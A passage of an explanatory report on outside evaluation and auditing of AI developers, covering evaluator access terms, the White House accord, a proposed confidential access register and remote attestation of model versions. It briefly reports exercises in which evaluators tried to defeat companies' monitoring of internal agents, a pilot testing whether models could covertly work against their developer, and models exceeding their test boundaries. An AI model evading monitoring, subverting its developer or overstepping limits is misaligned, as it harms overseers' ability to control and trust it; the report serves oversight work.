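Anthropic has come closer to keeping the pledge. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had begun work and would publish its risk assessments. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these in public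 as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

METR can't see customer data, however. It could find out a great deal about how Anthropic's staff use an unreleased model, but it couldn't read a Mythos customer's prompts. Depending on how Anthropic interprets "customer data", METR might not even see the list of customers. So the most thorough outside check either company has allowed covers internal use much better than restricted release.

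OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. These are short pilots with separate subjects:

| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
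| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Four months; limits on what it may publish from staff interviews |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | One run in the first phase |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
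| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

None of OpenAI's four pilots examines which customers have access. Apollo's check for subversion during internal use won't cover how many staff used the models or what they used them for. thezvi also observed that no pilot checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mikita Balesni, one of the three fired researchers, said he asked colleagues why OpenAI was still negotiating over access Altman had already promised, and that nobody had a good answer.

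Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves both who is on the assessors' teams and which staff they may interview. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism. Apollo can't publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can at least report the refusal and explain how it weakens the conclusions.

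Outsiders with privileged access have already found things that a developer's own statements might have left out. METR lists two exercises in which its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat a company's monitoring of its internal agents. One was at Anthropic, reported in March, and the other was at OpenAI, reported in October and carried out with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities and let outsiders test the company's claim that it monitored internal use.

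Time and staffing limit what evaluators can do. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Six people inside Anthropic can do more than three visitors, but they still have to choose which systems and records to examine.

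Publication terms matter as much as access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a pilot with several companies, acknowledges that some supporting details were removed from the published text without any marking. METR also offered companies a "silent exit option", which presumably let them drop out without public notice. It explained that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this influenced which redactions it contested. In some cases it refrained from making an unflattering claim.

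METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are more open about the evidence behind them. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark each conclusion that relied on non-public evidence. Readers still can't check that evidence, but they know where they are relying on METR's word instead of Anthropic's.

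Evaluators' financial ties are another concern. Anthropic's standard for independence is that an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic, but a damaging report could put their joint business at risk. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

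### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) summarises it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the document is one page long.

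Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each also promised that an outside auditor or evaluator would assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). An independent board committee would receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

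The outside audit could cover access, because a rule about who may use a model is a control. If Anthropic intends every Red Team customer to meet its requirements, an auditor could check whether a sample of them do. But the company decides what a control is intended to do, so an auditor could correctly report that a weak one, such as a rule admitting any organisation with a business registration, was operating as intended.

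The accord also leaves each company to arrange its own audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it doesn't set a common auditor or testing method, so a good result at one company might mean less than the same result at another. None of the four commitments requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the problem a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but auditors do need a standard to work to.

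OpenAI has presented its November pilots as part of its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro. The pilots examine alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, which is consistent with the accord's text. If they count as the required assessment, a company can apparently meet the accord without outsiders checking any of its customers.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels that readers could use to compare such arrangements. Level 1 is an audit of limited duration, and Level 4 is continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. OpenAI's pilots, which last weeks or months and cover subjects agreed in advance, would probably rank near the bottom. The paper also argues that publication can't replace audits, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

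### A confidential register of access

Developers could keep a register of everyone who has access to a restricted model and show it to a regulator or auditor, but not to the public. Each entry would give the organisation, the model version, which refusals were removed, the number of users, the dates of access and any exemption from data retention. For internal use of the model, developers could record how many staff had access each week and to which version.

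An auditor could check a random sample of entries instead of all of them. Suppose a register lists 200 organisations, ten of which don't meet the security requirements. An auditor who checks 20 at random has about a 66% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If only one organisation fails, the chance is 10%. Random checks can therefore detect widespread carelessness but will probably miss a single dangerous exception, so the auditor should also check each organisation that has access to the most powerful versions.

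Checking the organisations on the register would never reveal one that the developer had left out. To find it, the auditor would need to compare the register with records that the developer keeps for other reasons, such as bills and server logs. Cloud providers' records could also help. At launch, Glasswing partners could reach Mythos Preview through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as Anthropic's own, and those three companies presumably have billing records that Anthropic can't alter. A customer that paid nothing and ran the model on its own machines would be the hardest to find, and would most likely be a government.

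The method Anthropic used for unrepaired flaws would also work here. A developer could publish a hash of its register every month. The hash would reveal nothing about the customers, but a regulator that later obtained the June register could use the hash to confirm that the developer hadn't rewritten the register after an incident. If the developer published a separate hash for each entry, a customer could also check that the register recorded its own terms correctly. The developer would have to add a long random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone who guessed an entry's contents could confirm the guess by computing the hash.

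The register would be worth stealing because it would show attackers which organisations had the least restricted models and how many accounts each one had. Its keeper might also have a conflict of interest. The NSA, for example, would be a poor choice because it helps decide which models need government review and reportedly uses Mythos. An auditor that doesn't buy or use the models would be better, but it would need security good enough to protect the register.

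### Proving which model a customer uses

Even an accurate register records only what the developer believes or claims it is supplying. Technical proof would have to show that a particular customer receives the same model that evaluators tested.

One method is remote attestation. A chip in the server holds a secret key that its manufacturer installed. When the server starts, the chip hashes the software loaded onto the server and uses the key to sign a statement containing the hash. If that hash also covers the model's weights, an evaluator can record the hash of the version it tested, and an auditor can later check whether a customer's server reports the same hash without seeing the weights.

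This would show, as system cards do not, whether the version that outsiders tested in the spring is still the one that customers use in the autumn. It could also show whether a government had received a version that no independent tester had seen.

A single product may involve several models. When Fable's classifiers block a request, an older Claude model answers it, and the classifiers may run on separate computers. An attestation that covered only Fable's weights could be correct even if someone had switched off the classifiers. The attestation would have to cover the whole system, including the rules that decide which model answers, and the developer would have to renew it after every update.

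Attestation also shows only what one server is running, and the developer might have another server that it never mentions. It can't identify the person typing, either. If someone steals a hospital's account, the attestation will still correctly show that the server supplied the approved model to the approved account.

### What developers could publish safely

Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. This is a convincing reason to withhold customers' prompts, which may contain patient details or describe flaws that a bank hasn't yet fixed. It is a fairly convincing reason to withhold a full customer list, particularly the names of small organisations that attackers wouldn't otherwise have thought to target. The argument is weaker for companies like Apple and Microsoft,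 which Anthropic named at the start without any obvious harm.

Letting more people inspect the evidence also carries risks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information. The same month, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had exceeded the boundaries set for them during tests at two outside partners. Each new evaluator with an unreleased model or a customer list gives attackers another target, so a few well-protected evaluators with broad access may be safer than many with limited access.

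These reasons don't apply to totals. A developer could publish how many organisations have each tier of access, how many users they have, how many don't have their prompts retained and how many lost access for breaking the rules. It could give the same figures for its staff, and the date internal use of each model began. It could combine small groups to avoid identifying a customer, such as the only water company in a small country. Competitors would learn something about demand, but both companies already publish selected figures when these make a programme look successful.

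Outsiders would still have to trust the developer's totals unless an auditor checked them against a register. With that check, outsiders could tell whether the number of organisations using a restricted model had grown from 200 to 5,000, even without knowing which organisations had access.
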